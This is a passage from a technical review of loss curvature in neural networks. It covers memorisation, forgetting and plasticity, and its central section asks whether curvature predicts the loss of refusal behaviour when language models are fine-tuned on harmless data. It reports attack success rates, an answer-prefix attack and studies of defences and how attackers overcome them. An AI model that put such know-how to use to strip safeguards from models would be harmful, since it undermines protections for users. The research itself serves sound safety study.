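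It is also unclear how much the language-model result depends on curvature. Deleting the smallest singular values of the weight matrices, which requires no curvature estimate, cut recitation of training passages to 3.0% and of quotes to 17.5%, with a perplexity of 22.5. The K-FAC edit gave almost the same numbers.

Curvature mattered more in a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model. Merullo and colleagues trained one on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images, and it could learn those labels only by memorising them. They then edited its first and last layers.

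| | Original | Singular-value edit | K-FAC edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the memorised wrong label | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Gives the true label of those images | 10.5% | 58.9% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 67.8% | 71.7% |

### Why a memorised item looks flat on average

Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 items. Each item's loss has curvature 100 along a direction of its own, 1 along a direction that all the items share, and 0 along the other items' own directions. All these directions are perpendicular. Averaged over the items, the curvature is 100/1,000 = 0.1 along each item's own direction and 1 along the shared one. The shared direction has ten times the average curvature, although each item's loss is 100 times as sensitive to its own direction as to the shared one.

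Averaging dilutes the items' sharp directions. Merullo and colleagues describe these directions as largely cancelling, which is less accurate because no example contributes negative curvature to the Fisher matrix. With 20 million tokens, the dilution can be far stronger than in this example.

The quadratic approximation gives these rises in loss for four different moves:

| Move | Rise in average loss | Rise for item 1 |
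|---|---|---|
| 0.5 along item 1's direction | 0.0125 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 in total, spread equally over all 1,000 items' directions | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.5 along the shared direction | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 along every item's direction at once (total length 15.8) | 12.5 | 12.5 |

A rise of 12.5 in an item's loss divides the probability of the memorised answer by about 270,000. The first two moves have the same length and raise the average loss by the same amount, so the average spectrum cannot distinguish them, but the first erases one memory and the second harms none noticeably. Whether a flat direction is safe to change therefore depends on both its eigenvalue and how training distributes its movement among the items.

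Evidence is mixed on whether individual memorised examples have high curvature. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) reports that images with high curvature were mislabelled or unusual. Merullo and colleagues say that work measured curvature with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, though they consider the difference unimportant here. In diffusion models, average curvature tracks how much a model memorises overall, but *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the curvature of a single image poorly predicted how often the model copied it.

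### Follow-up with exact Fisher matrices

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the deletion experiment on small networks, where they could compute each layer's exact Fisher matrix instead of the K-FAC approximation. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the 45 or so steepest directions of the first layer, accuracy on real images stayed near its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so the procedure could not separate the two.

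The separation also depended on the data they used to measure curvature. In a second experiment, they gave 10% of the real images wrong labels. When they edited all the layers using a Fisher matrix computed on correctly labelled images, the network began to ignore the wrong labels. The separation broke down when they also included mislabelled images in the data for the Fisher matrix. One likely reason is that a tenth of the training images were mislabelled, so averaging diluted them much less than it would a fact that appears once in 20 million tokens.

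They also computed the Fisher matrix of one image at a time and deleted its steepest directions from the network. Afterwards, the network still classified real images correctly more often than noise images, which fits the idea that memorised items rely on a few sharp directions. But removing nine directions belonging to one noise image reduced accuracy over all the noise images from 100% to 75.6%. In the same test with a mislabelled image, accuracy over all the mislabelled images was 99.8%. Some memories thus share directions, unlike those in the example of 1,000 items.

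Bernstein and colleagues offer a linear model that helps explain why deletion can remove useful skills too. Some of its input features predict the answer, and the others are random "barcodes" that only help identify individual examples. Suppose there are 250 barcode features with variance 1 and effectively 1,000 training examples. A useful feature can be distinguished from the barcodes only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(250/1,000) = 1.5. A useful feature with variance 1.2 cannot be distinguished from them, so deletion removes it as well.

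In this model, deleting directions makes predictions worse when few labels are wrong and can improve them when many are. This may be why editing improved the vision transformer, which had learned many wrong labels, but increased the language model's loss on ordinary text.

### Deletion moves the weights further than a small update

Deleting a component c·uvᵀ moves the weights a distance |c| along uvᵀ. Even if each direction is flat, removing millions of components at once can move the weights very far, as in the last row of the table for the 1,000 items. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that the Fisher matrix describes only small changes and that deletion is not small. Deletion therefore shows that the network uses its weights along flat directions, but not that a short training run in those directions would destroy the same knowledge.

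The deleted part was also less flat than the name suggests, since it contained 40% of the total curvature in each matrix that Merullo and colleagues edited in the language model. Its eigenvalues were individually small but numerous, as in the slowly decaying spectra that Meterez and colleagues measured.

*Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, where Merullo and colleagues work, concedes that the edit can damage useful skills such as arithmetic. It suggests training these skills back in afterwards, but whether this would work is an open question.

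### Fine-tuning only in flat directions

A more direct test is to fine-tune a model only in flat directions and measure what it forgets. In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured K-FAC curvature on 256 web texts and allowed only weight changes outside the steepest directions. They trained two models on 100,000 mathematics examples, then tested their factual recall without reference texts. The table includes replay, which mixes some of the general text into the new training data.

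| | Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | Gemma-3-1B, GSM8K | Gemma-3-1B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0% | 64.4% | 0.0% | 35.7% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 59.3% | 44.9% | 36.9% | 22.5% |
| Replay | 61.2% | 59.8% | 36.8% | 13.9% |
| Flat directions only | 58.4% | 58.7% | 36.9% | 32.5% |

When training was restricted to flat directions, both models learned about as much mathematics as with plain fine-tuning and kept about 91% of their TriviaQA score, compared with 70% or less. This is good evidence that networks can learn in flat directions without losing most of their facts. The 256 texts can have mentioned only a few of the facts that TriviaQA covers, so many directions that matter only for other facts probably looked flat and stayed open to training. Training on the mathematics examples evidently did not move the weights far enough along those directions to erase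 most of these facts.

The remaining loss of 9% is an average. Xiao and colleagues did not sort the questions by how common the facts are, so the loss on rare facts could be much larger.

Their unlearning experiments show that training in flat directions can also erase memorised text. They trained Llama-2-7B to forget passages from books, again allowing only changes in directions that were flat on the data they wanted to preserve. Verbatim recall fell from 99.7 to 11.6, below the 14.2 of a model retrained without those passages. A direction's steepness on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its importance for other text.

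Another of their experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter model to forget facts about invented authors while keeping its other abilities. It compared updates restricted to flat directions with updates restricted to the same number of random or steep ones. At the highest learning rate, the model lost some of its other abilities with random or steep directions but not with flat ones, which also gave better forgetting. The protection therefore depends on which directions can change, not just on how many.

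*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) applied the same idea to correcting facts, changing 3,000 of them in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using only low-curvature directions. GSM8K accuracy was 73.5% before the edits and 76.0% after, compared with 50.0% after plain fine-tuning. In the OLMo experiment, deleting the low-curvature part had lowered the model's GSM8K score by a third, so a skill can depend on flat directions and still survive training that moves the weights along them.

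Their evidence about facts is weaker. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed at 69.5%, but it was still 69.3% after plain fine-tuning, so this test could hardly detect damage. Their other tests covered instruction-following, science questions and common misconceptions, and none measured recall of rare facts.

### What training does to old facts

Fine-tuning can hide old facts without erasing them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on the biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B. They then trained it on new people whose biographies resembled those of group B. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered even though group A was no longer in the training data, and then slowly declined.

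They explain this with a simple memory model in which each fact has a key

k = √α·μ + √(1 − α)·e

where μ is the same for all facts, e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. When the new answers have something in common, their errors push in the same direction. The update then moves the internal representations of all the old facts together, at a speed proportional to α. This makes the old answers hard to read out but leaves the differences between the facts mostly intact. The network's normalisation layer reverses the shift once the model has learned the new facts. Smaller changes that are specific to each fact continue to accumulate, and these cause the lasting loss. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts.

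Palit and colleagues did not measure curvature, but their account suggests that the direction that moves all the old facts together would be steep on data containing them, because it affects every one. Changes to individual facts should be much flatter, because each affects only a few examples. If so, avoiding steep directions would mainly prevent the temporary loss and leave much of the lasting one. Low average curvature would then be least reassuring for rare facts that resemble the new ones, because in this model old facts drift towards the answers of new facts with similar keys.

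The correlations in *MixSD* (2026) fit the first part of this account. Models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters forgot more when their updates lay in directions of high Fisher value, with correlations of 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57. The direction of the update predicted forgetting much better than its size. This is evidence that changing high-curvature directions is harmful, but it is only weak evidence about whether changing the flattest ones is safe.

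Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, doubt that protecting parameters prevents lasting loss of knowledge. They analyse a one-layer transformer and conclude that penalties such as elastic weight consolidation change how fast the parameters converge but not where they end up, so the tendency to forget remains. This cannot be true in general, because a fixed penalty on a quadratic loss does move the minimum. Wang and colleagues also found that replaying even a small amount of old data greatly reduced forgetting. The results were less consistent on Llama-2-7B, where replay slightly outperformed the flat-direction method, and Gemma-3-1B, where it caused more forgetting than plain fine-tuning.

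## Does curvature predict the loss of safety behaviour in fine-tuning?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on harmless data can undo this training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (*When Safety Routing Breaks*, 2026) fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

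| Version of the model | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |

Training on 100 examples took only about 25 steps, and it also lowered the standard model's accuracy on the MMLU exam from 68.6% to 55.0%.

If refusals depend on only a few sensitive directions, it is puzzling that fine-tuning removes them. Springer and colleagues cite a finding that removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroys its safety behaviour, while removing a random 3% has almost no effect. Suppose 1,000 of a model's 3 billion directions are sensitive. A random update would put, on average, one three-millionth of its squared length into them, which should do almost no harm. Fine-tuning must therefore reach the sensitive directions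 systematically.

### How a harmless gradient could drift into sensitive directions

The simplest explanation for the loss of safety behaviour is that the fine-tuning gradient points partly into the sensitive directions from the start. Springer and colleagues accept that this happens with some data, but argue that safety can also fail when the gradient starts out almost perpendicular to those directions. They call the circumstances in which the second kind of failure happens the alignment instability condition.

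Let F be the Fisher matrix on safety examples and M the space spanned by its top d eigenvectors. Let g and H be the gradient and the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights. The condition has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the top d eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to at most a small number ε.
- Initial orthogonality: the part of g that lies in M has length at most ε.
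- Curvature coupling: the part of Hg that lies in M has length at least γ, after multiplication by the square root of F, which gives more weight to directions with more safety curvature.

Low-rank sensitivity is a strict requirement. Meterez and colleagues found that a substantial share of a language model's curvature on ordinary text lay in a slowly decaying tail of the spectrum.

The argument then treats training as gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, where time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

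1. The weights move with velocity −g.
2. As they move, the gradient changes at a rate set by H, so the weights also accelerate. At the start, the acceleration is Hg.
3. After a short time t, the weights have therefore moved by about −tg + ½t²Hg.
4. The first term has almost no component in M, because of initial orthogonality. The second moves the weights into M by at least ½γt², in the weighted units of the coupling condition.
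5. The damage to safety behaviour is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, or half the square of this weighted distance. It is therefore at least about γ²t⁴/8.

A model with two parameters, u and v, shows the effect. Suppose the safety loss is ½u² and the fine-tuning loss is −v + 0.1uv, with both parameters starting at 0. The fine-tuning gradient has no component along u at first, so training only raises v. Once v is positive, the gradient also has a component along u, which moves u away from 0. At time t, u is about −0.05t² and the safety loss is about 0.00125t⁴, or 0.00125 at t = 1 and 0.02 at t = 2.

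Doubling the training time multiplies the damage to safety behaviour by 16, so a model can seem stable for a while and then fail quickly. Springer and colleagues use this scaling to explain why safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly.

### Gaps in the fourth-power law

The proof has a gap. Its lower bound on the damage subtracts an error term proportional to t³, which is much larger than t⁴ when t is small. The bound can therefore be negative, and a negative bound does not guarantee any damage.

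The two-weight network can meet all three parts of the condition without any damage. Its old task, to output 1 for the input 1, stands in for safety behaviour, and fine-tuning starts from (1,1) with the loss ½(w₂² − w₁²). The gradient there is (−1,1), which is perpendicular to the steep direction (1,1). Multiplying the gradient by the fine-tuning Hessian gives (1,1), so the coupling condition holds with γ = 2, and the law predicts damage of at least ½t⁴. But under gradient flow the weights are eᵗ and e⁻ᵗ, so their product, which is the network's output for the input 1, stays at 1.

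The weights in this example drift into the steep direction, and this drift exactly offsets the fourth-order damage that a straight move along the flat direction (1,−1) would do. Fourth-power damage can therefore occur without curvature coupling, and coupling can prevent it. If the gradient is initially perpendicular to every direction with safety curvature, the outputs on safety examples change at most in proportion to t², so the damage can grow no faster than t⁴ at first. A t⁴ rate is therefore plausible but not guaranteed.

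Real gradients are also never exactly perpendicular to M. If g has weighted length a inside M, this initial overlap causes damage of about ½a²t², which exceeds γ²t⁴/8 until t reaches 2a/γ.

Springer and colleagues conclude that defences which remove the sensitive component from updates fail because curvature turns training back toward the sensitive directions. That conclusion does not apply to a defence that removes the component at every step, since the weights then never move along those directions. Such a defence can still fail if the sensitive directions change during training. Springer and colleagues extend their result to that case, but only if the coupling is stronger than the effect of the change.

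They did not test the law itself. They measured harmfulness only at the end of training, so they had no curve to compare with t⁴, and they did not estimate γ, because they thought the second-order analysis would take too much computation. But γ requires only the product Hg, a single Hessian-vector product that takes little computation. The weighted length of Hg can then be calculated from its dot products with the gradients of individual safety examples.

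Guo and colleagues provide an indirect check. They picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful training examples. When the model version with 256 extra safety examples was fine-tuned on them, its attack success rate rose to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random Alpaca examples. Avoiding initial overlap therefore helped but fell far short of preserving safety. This is consistent with drift, but also with the simpler explanation that large steps disturbed the whole model.

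### Testing the overlap score

Springer and colleagues tested whether movement in sharp directions correlates with harm. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Another language model rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
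|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 GSM8K problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

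They estimated the Fisher matrix F for each weight matrix from 100 safe completions, using the random projection to 4,096 dimensions. They then applied the same projection to the weight change from fine-tuning to get a vector x and computed the overlap score xᵀFx. This score is twice the damage the quadratic formula predicts for that weight matrix.

With full fine-tuning, the overlap scores for risky financial advice and bad medical advice resembled those for answers to harmful requests, and the scores for the benign datasets were much lower. The exception was a set of harmless Alpaca examples that an earlier study had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Fine-tuning on them raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models, but their overlap scores did not clearly differ from those of the benign datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection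 was too noisy or that Alpaca is too varied.

This exception weakens the result a lot, because it is the clearest case of the puzzle the theory is meant to explain. The financial and medical datasets make a model more harmful, but this is less surprising because they contain deliberately bad advice. The GSM8K problems raise a similar doubt, because they are harmless but fine-tuning on them raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, closer to the effect of bad medical advice than to that of dialogue summaries. If their overlap score was as low as those of the other benign datasets, it failed to predict most of this harm.

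With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that either LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which a Fisher matrix computed before training does not capture, or the coupling term matters more with LoRA.

The paper presents the overlap score as a way to assess risk before deployment. Computing the score requires no harmful test requests, but it does require the weight change, so a provider would have to fine-tune the model first and could then test it on harmful requests directly. The paper reports no comparison with the size of the weight change alone. Larger updates automatically raise the score, so this comparison would show how much the curvature adds.

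### Safety curvature before and after fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues compared the curvature of safety behaviour with that of ordinary knowledge. They computed empirical Fisher matrices from 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and from 100 science questions paired with correct answers, treating each weight matrix as a separate block. Before extra safety training, the top eigenvalues accounted for 49% of the sum of the 64 largest for safety, compared with 27% for the science questions. In one of the last layers, the shares were 72% and 22%.

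Some of this gap may come from the wording of the answers. Refusals resemble one another, so their gradients probably do too, and similar gradients produce one dominant eigenvalue. Comparing the refusals with equally repetitive harmless answers would help separate the effect of repetition from that of refusal itself.

Extra safety training reduced the top safety eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the top eigenvalue of an output-side weight matrix in the last layer by a factor of 11.2, while the top eigenvalues in the middle layers kept falling. In a model trained to answer science questions, the corresponding eigenvalue for those questions rose by a factor of only 1.2. Accuracy on the questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, a much smaller loss than the collapse in refusals.

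The rise in the last layer was measured after the damage, so it does not help predict that damage. Safety was not robust, even though the safety spectrum before fine-tuning was flatter than in the standard model, which would suggest robustness.

### Whether safety behaviour is sharp or flat

Springer and colleagues describe safety behaviour as sharp, whereas Guo and colleagues argue that alignment makes it flatter. These descriptions are partly compatible because a spectrum can be both concentrated and flat. Concentration depends on the ratios between eigenvalues, and flatness depends on their absolute size. But damage in the quadratic formula depends on absolute size, so if every eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller, the same update should do a hundredth of the damage.

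The empirical Fisher probably exaggerates the flattening. With two possible answers, raising the probability of a refusal from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts an example's weight a hundredfold in the empirical Fisher but only ninefold in the true one. Guo and colleagues also took their 100 harmful requests from the safety training data, so the hundredfold drop may show little more than that the model had learned to refuse those requests.

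The same effect would raise the eigenvalues again when fine-tuning makes refusals less likely. It doesn't explain why the eigenvalues rose in the last layers and kept falling in the middle ones, so this difference between layers is better evidence of a specific change in the network.

Neither study can show how many directions safety depends on, because 100 examples give at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

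Experiments that perturb the weights directly help to reconcile the sharp and flat descriptions. Peng and colleagues, as summarised in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), describe a safety basin, a region around the aligned weights where a model stays safe. Safety collapses abruptly at its edge. *AsFT* (2025) reports that the basin is much wider along the line from the unaligned to the aligned weights than along a harmful direction nearly perpendicular to it. Random perturbations have almost no component along a few sensitive directions, so a basin can look wide when tested with them and still be narrow along those directions. As a defence, *LoX* (2025) moves the aligned weights further from the unaligned ones, along the strongest components of the alignment update.

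Refusal can also collapse abruptly when curvature is smooth, because refusing is close to a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a model always picks the likelier of refusing and complying. If its probability of refusing falls from 99% to 60%, the loss on the refusal rises by 0.50, but the model still refuses. A further fall to 40% raises the loss by only 0.41, and the model now complies. Even with an accurate prediction of the loss, predicting attack success would therefore require knowing the loss at which the model starts to comply.

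### Whether fine-tuning erases refusals

Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's internal signals about harmful requests mostly intact, but changes how its last layers turn them into an answer. To test this, they converted the model's internal state after each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. They then compared the highest score for a refusal token with the highest score for a compliant token at the first position of the answer. In the aligned model, the refusal score was higher in the layers near the output. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

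They then used activation patching, which replaces one model's internal state with another's on the same request. Putting the aligned model's state after the last layer into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the difference between the refusal and compliance scores. Such a high figure is expected, because only a normalisation step and the unembedding matrix come after the last layer, so the state there almost completely determines the scores. The smaller effects of patches in earlier layers are more informative, since they suggest that the fine-tuned later layers undid part of the restored signal.

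Refusals were also easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and after 5,000 examples, 50 were enough. Without any retraining, starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% for the model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the one with about 10,000. But an answer that starts with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal whatever the request was. The quick recovery with retraining is stronger evidence, although Guo and colleagues report only general benchmarks for the repaired models, which don't measure whether they now refuse harmless requests too.

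If fine-tuning suppresses refusals rather than erasing them, curvature measured at the aligned weights may show which weight changes disrupt refusals, but it cannot show how easily later training would restore them.

### Protecting safety with a Fisher penalty

If safety curvature identifies the parameters that refusals depend on, penalising changes to those parameters should preserve refusals. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested this with elastic weight consolidation. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it on harmless data with several methods for preventing forgetting. A-GEM stores safety examples and removes the part of each update that conflicts with their current gradient. DER mixes stored safety examples into training and keeps the model's output scores on them close to their original values.

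| | Mathematics: attack success | Mathematics: accuracy | Code: attack success | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

Elastic weight consolidation only weakly protected safety behaviour during fine-tuning on mathematics, and it blocked much of the learning during fine-tuning on code. A better-tuned penalty might have helped, but a method that accurately identified the parameters that matter for safety should not have both problems. Elastic weight consolidation uses a diagonal approximation of the Fisher matrix, so these results are stronger evidence against that approximation than against curvature in general.

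A-GEM's result is harder to reconcile with the claim by Springer and colleagues that first-order defences are insufficient, because A-GEM uses only gradients. However, it computes the safety gradient afresh at the current weights, so it can follow sensitive directions as they change. It became less reliable when harmful examples made up 10% of the mathematics data, with an attack success rate of 16.6%, compared with 2.3% for DER. In the same test, though, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% for the plainly fine-tuned model.

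### Repairing safety along flat directions

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses curvature to repair models after fine-tuning. The method raises the loss on harmful text while trying to keep the benign task's loss unchanged. It multiplies the gradient of the harmful text's loss by the inverse of an approximate Hessian, built mainly from benign data. This treats directions with low benign curvature as free to change and lets the parameters move further along them. For the same gradient, a direction with curvature 0.01 gets a step 100 times as long as a direction with curvature 1.

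In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on general instructions raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5%, and the repair lowered it to 3.0%. The best competing method reached 8.1%. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.4% before the repair to 76.5% after it. None of the methods compared applied the same update without the curvature matrix, so the comparison doesn't show how much curvature contributed.

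The repaired model was still fragile. It complied with 63.0% of harmful requests when an attack started its answer with a few words that were not a refusal, compared with 47.4% for the original model and 78.4% for the fine-tuned one.

Bach and colleagues justify the method by reporting that fine-tuning barely changes the loss landscape on harmful text. They varied the weights of Llama-3-8B along two directions and compared the loss surface's curvature before and after fine-tuning. It differed by 1.46% for harmful text and 20.37% for general text, and they infer that fine-tuning leaves safety mechanisms largely intact. But if a model's refusals can fail while this measure hardly changes, it is a poor warning sign. The measure also covers only two directions, so it could easily miss the ones that fine-tuning changed.

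### Making harmful training slower

Other defences interpret curvature the opposite way, taking a low eigenvalue to mean slow learning. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) proposes increasing the Hessian's condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value) on harmful data. In the classical theory of gradient descent, the guaranteed rate of convergence is slow when this ratio is high.

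Training can progress quickly even when its guaranteed rate is slow, as Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. If the whole distance to the minimum lies along the steepest direction, one well-chosen step reaches the minimum, however high the condition number is. Their method, BECON, therefore also makes the gradient of the harmful loss small. It takes a short step that reduces the harmful loss, measures the reduction and trains the model to make that reduction smaller.

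They tested the two parts separately on Llama-2-7B, which they then fine-tuned on mathematics data with 20% harmful examples. Harmful responses fell from 23.9% to 20.1% with the condition-number terms alone, to 10.4% with the gradient term alone and to 3.7% with both. The gradient term thus had the larger effect, and even the condition-number terms depend largely on gradients, because the method estimates the extreme singular values from the largest and smallest gradients among small groups of harmful examples.

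BECON delays the effect of harmful training but does not prevent it. When an attacker trained only on harmful examples, the share of harmful responses was 1.0% after 5 passes through the data, 27.5% after 20 and 52.5% after 100. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 increased the share from 1.0% to 34.3%.

These defences flatten different losses. *Antibody* (2026) flattens the loss on harmful examples, so that later harmful training has less influence on the model. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) flattens the alignment loss with respect to a set of safety-critical parameters, so that changing them damages alignment less.

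Guo and colleagues tried to flatten the fine-tuning loss itself with ASAM, a method that favours weights whose loss stays low under small perturbations. They applied it to models with 256 extra safety examples. ASAM lowered the attack success rate after 100 Alpaca examples from 72.4% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 85.7% to 77.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. After 5,000 examples, the rates with ASAM were 52.1% for Qwen and 67.3% for Llama. The rates were lower with LoRA, at 0.1% for Qwen and 24.5% for Llama after 100 examples, and 21.2% and 58.8% after 5,000.

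Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that an attacker can overcome a broad class of defences that only slow training down. An attacker who knows enough about such a defence can restore fast training, though this increases the model's size linearly.

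## Does the loss of curvature cause the loss of plasticity?

The spectral-collapse explanation of plasticity loss, like defences that slow harmful fine-tuning, relies on the assumption that a network's curvature governs how fast it learns. According to this explanation, gradient descent makes too little progress along directions with small eigenvalues, and networks stop learning new tasks because too many of their eigenvalues have become small. Experiments support a weaker form of the first claim, that learning along these directions is slow but important. The second claim is still open, because several other changes in a network can both slow its learning and shrink its eigenvalues.

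### Where the gradient points

Gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient, so we can find out where a network learns by checking which Hessian eigenvectors the gradient lies along. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) measured the share of the gradient's squared length that lay in the span of the top k eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes, for several image classifiers. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, the share started small and rose close to 1 early in training, even though the MNIST network had about 90,000 parameters.

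They also used a measure that requires no eigenvectors, the cosine similarity between the gradient g and the product Hg. This similarity is close to 0 for a random direction in the whole parameter space, and they estimated it at about 0.87 for a random direction in the space spanned by the top ten eigenvectors. The measured averages ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across networks with different activation functions, batch sizes and learning rates, and the average was 0.89 for a network trained with Adam. The space spanned by the top ten eigenvectors changed little over hundreds of steps, while the next ten eigenvectors rotated quickly.

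Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may happen mostly in this small space. A short step −ηg lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², so a step along only the part of g in this space should lower it almost as much. If that were right, a network would need only a few high-curvature directions to learn, and losing the curvature of all the others would hardly matter.

### Training without the steepest directions

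Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, tested this by changing the updates. They trained small networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples, until the gradient lay almost entirely along the top k eigenvectors. From then on, they either kept only the part of each update along those eigenvectors or removed that part, recomputing the eigenvectors at every step.

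When the updates kept only their steep part, the training loss stopped falling. With that part removed, the loss fell as fast as in ordinary training, although the updates had lost most of their length. The networks still had plenty to learn at this point, with training accuracy at about 53% for an image network on CIFAR-10 and 69% for a transformer that classified sentences.

Song and colleagues explain the result with a two-parameter loss, L = ½(1000x² + y²), whose curvature is 1,000 along x and 1 along y. Each SGD step uses either L + 100xy or L − 100xy, chosen at random, and a learning rate of 0.0001.

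1. Each step shrinks x by 10% and then shifts it by 0.01y in a random direction, because the two versions disagree about the slope along x.
2. The shifts keep x from reaching zero. It ends up fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.023y.
3. The slope of L along x is 1000x, so it is typically about 23y, while the slope along y is only y. About 99.8% of the gradient's squared length therefore lies along x.
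4. The fluctuation in x accounts for only about a third of the loss. Moving along x cannot remove that third, because each new step brings new noise.
5. The other two thirds can fall only if y shrinks, which happens by 0.01% per step.

The gradient aligns with the steep directions because SGD keeps pushing the weights off the valley floor, while lasting progress happens along the floor. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to gradients computed on all the training data, the alignment quickly disappeared, and it returned when they switched back to SGD. At high learning rates, even full-data training bounced across the valley. The gradient then aligned with the steep directions again, and the part of the updates along those directions again did not lower the loss.

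The linear argument of Gur-Ari and colleagues fails because it leaves out the second-order cost of a step. Suppose the weights are a distance c from the minimum along a direction with curvature λ, and the noise in the gradient has variance κ². The expected change in loss from one step is −ηλ²c² + ½η²λ(λ²c² + κ²), which is negative only if

η < 2λc²/(λ²c² + κ²)

In the example, when x is at its typical distance from zero, the right-hand side is 0.0001. That equals the learning rate, so steps along x neither raise nor lower the loss on average. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for quadratic losses. If the eigenvalues of the steep directions are far enough above the rest, then for a range of step sizes, updates along the steep directions raise the loss and updates along the others lower it. The proof assumes a clear gap in the spectrum,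 which the tail of a language model's spectrum lacks, so the division between useless and useful directions may be less clean there.

These results are often summarised as learning in the "bulk", which can mislead. For Song and colleagues, the bulk is everything outside the top k eigenvectors, so with k = 10 it contains the eleventh-steepest direction as well as the flattest. Their experiment shows that the ten steepest directions are not enough for learning, but not how far down the spectrum useful learning goes. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) defines a different bulk, based on how the final weights depend on the initial ones, and training confined to that bulk makes no progress.

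Lewandowski and colleagues measured the overlap between the gradient g and its product with the Hessian, Hg, at the start of each new task, and found it lower with leaky ReLU units than with ReLU or tanh units. They conclude that leaky ReLU networks explore more directions, which would explain why their updates kept growing. But these networks lost plasticity too, so a low overlap did not prevent the loss.

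### How much loss the tail holds

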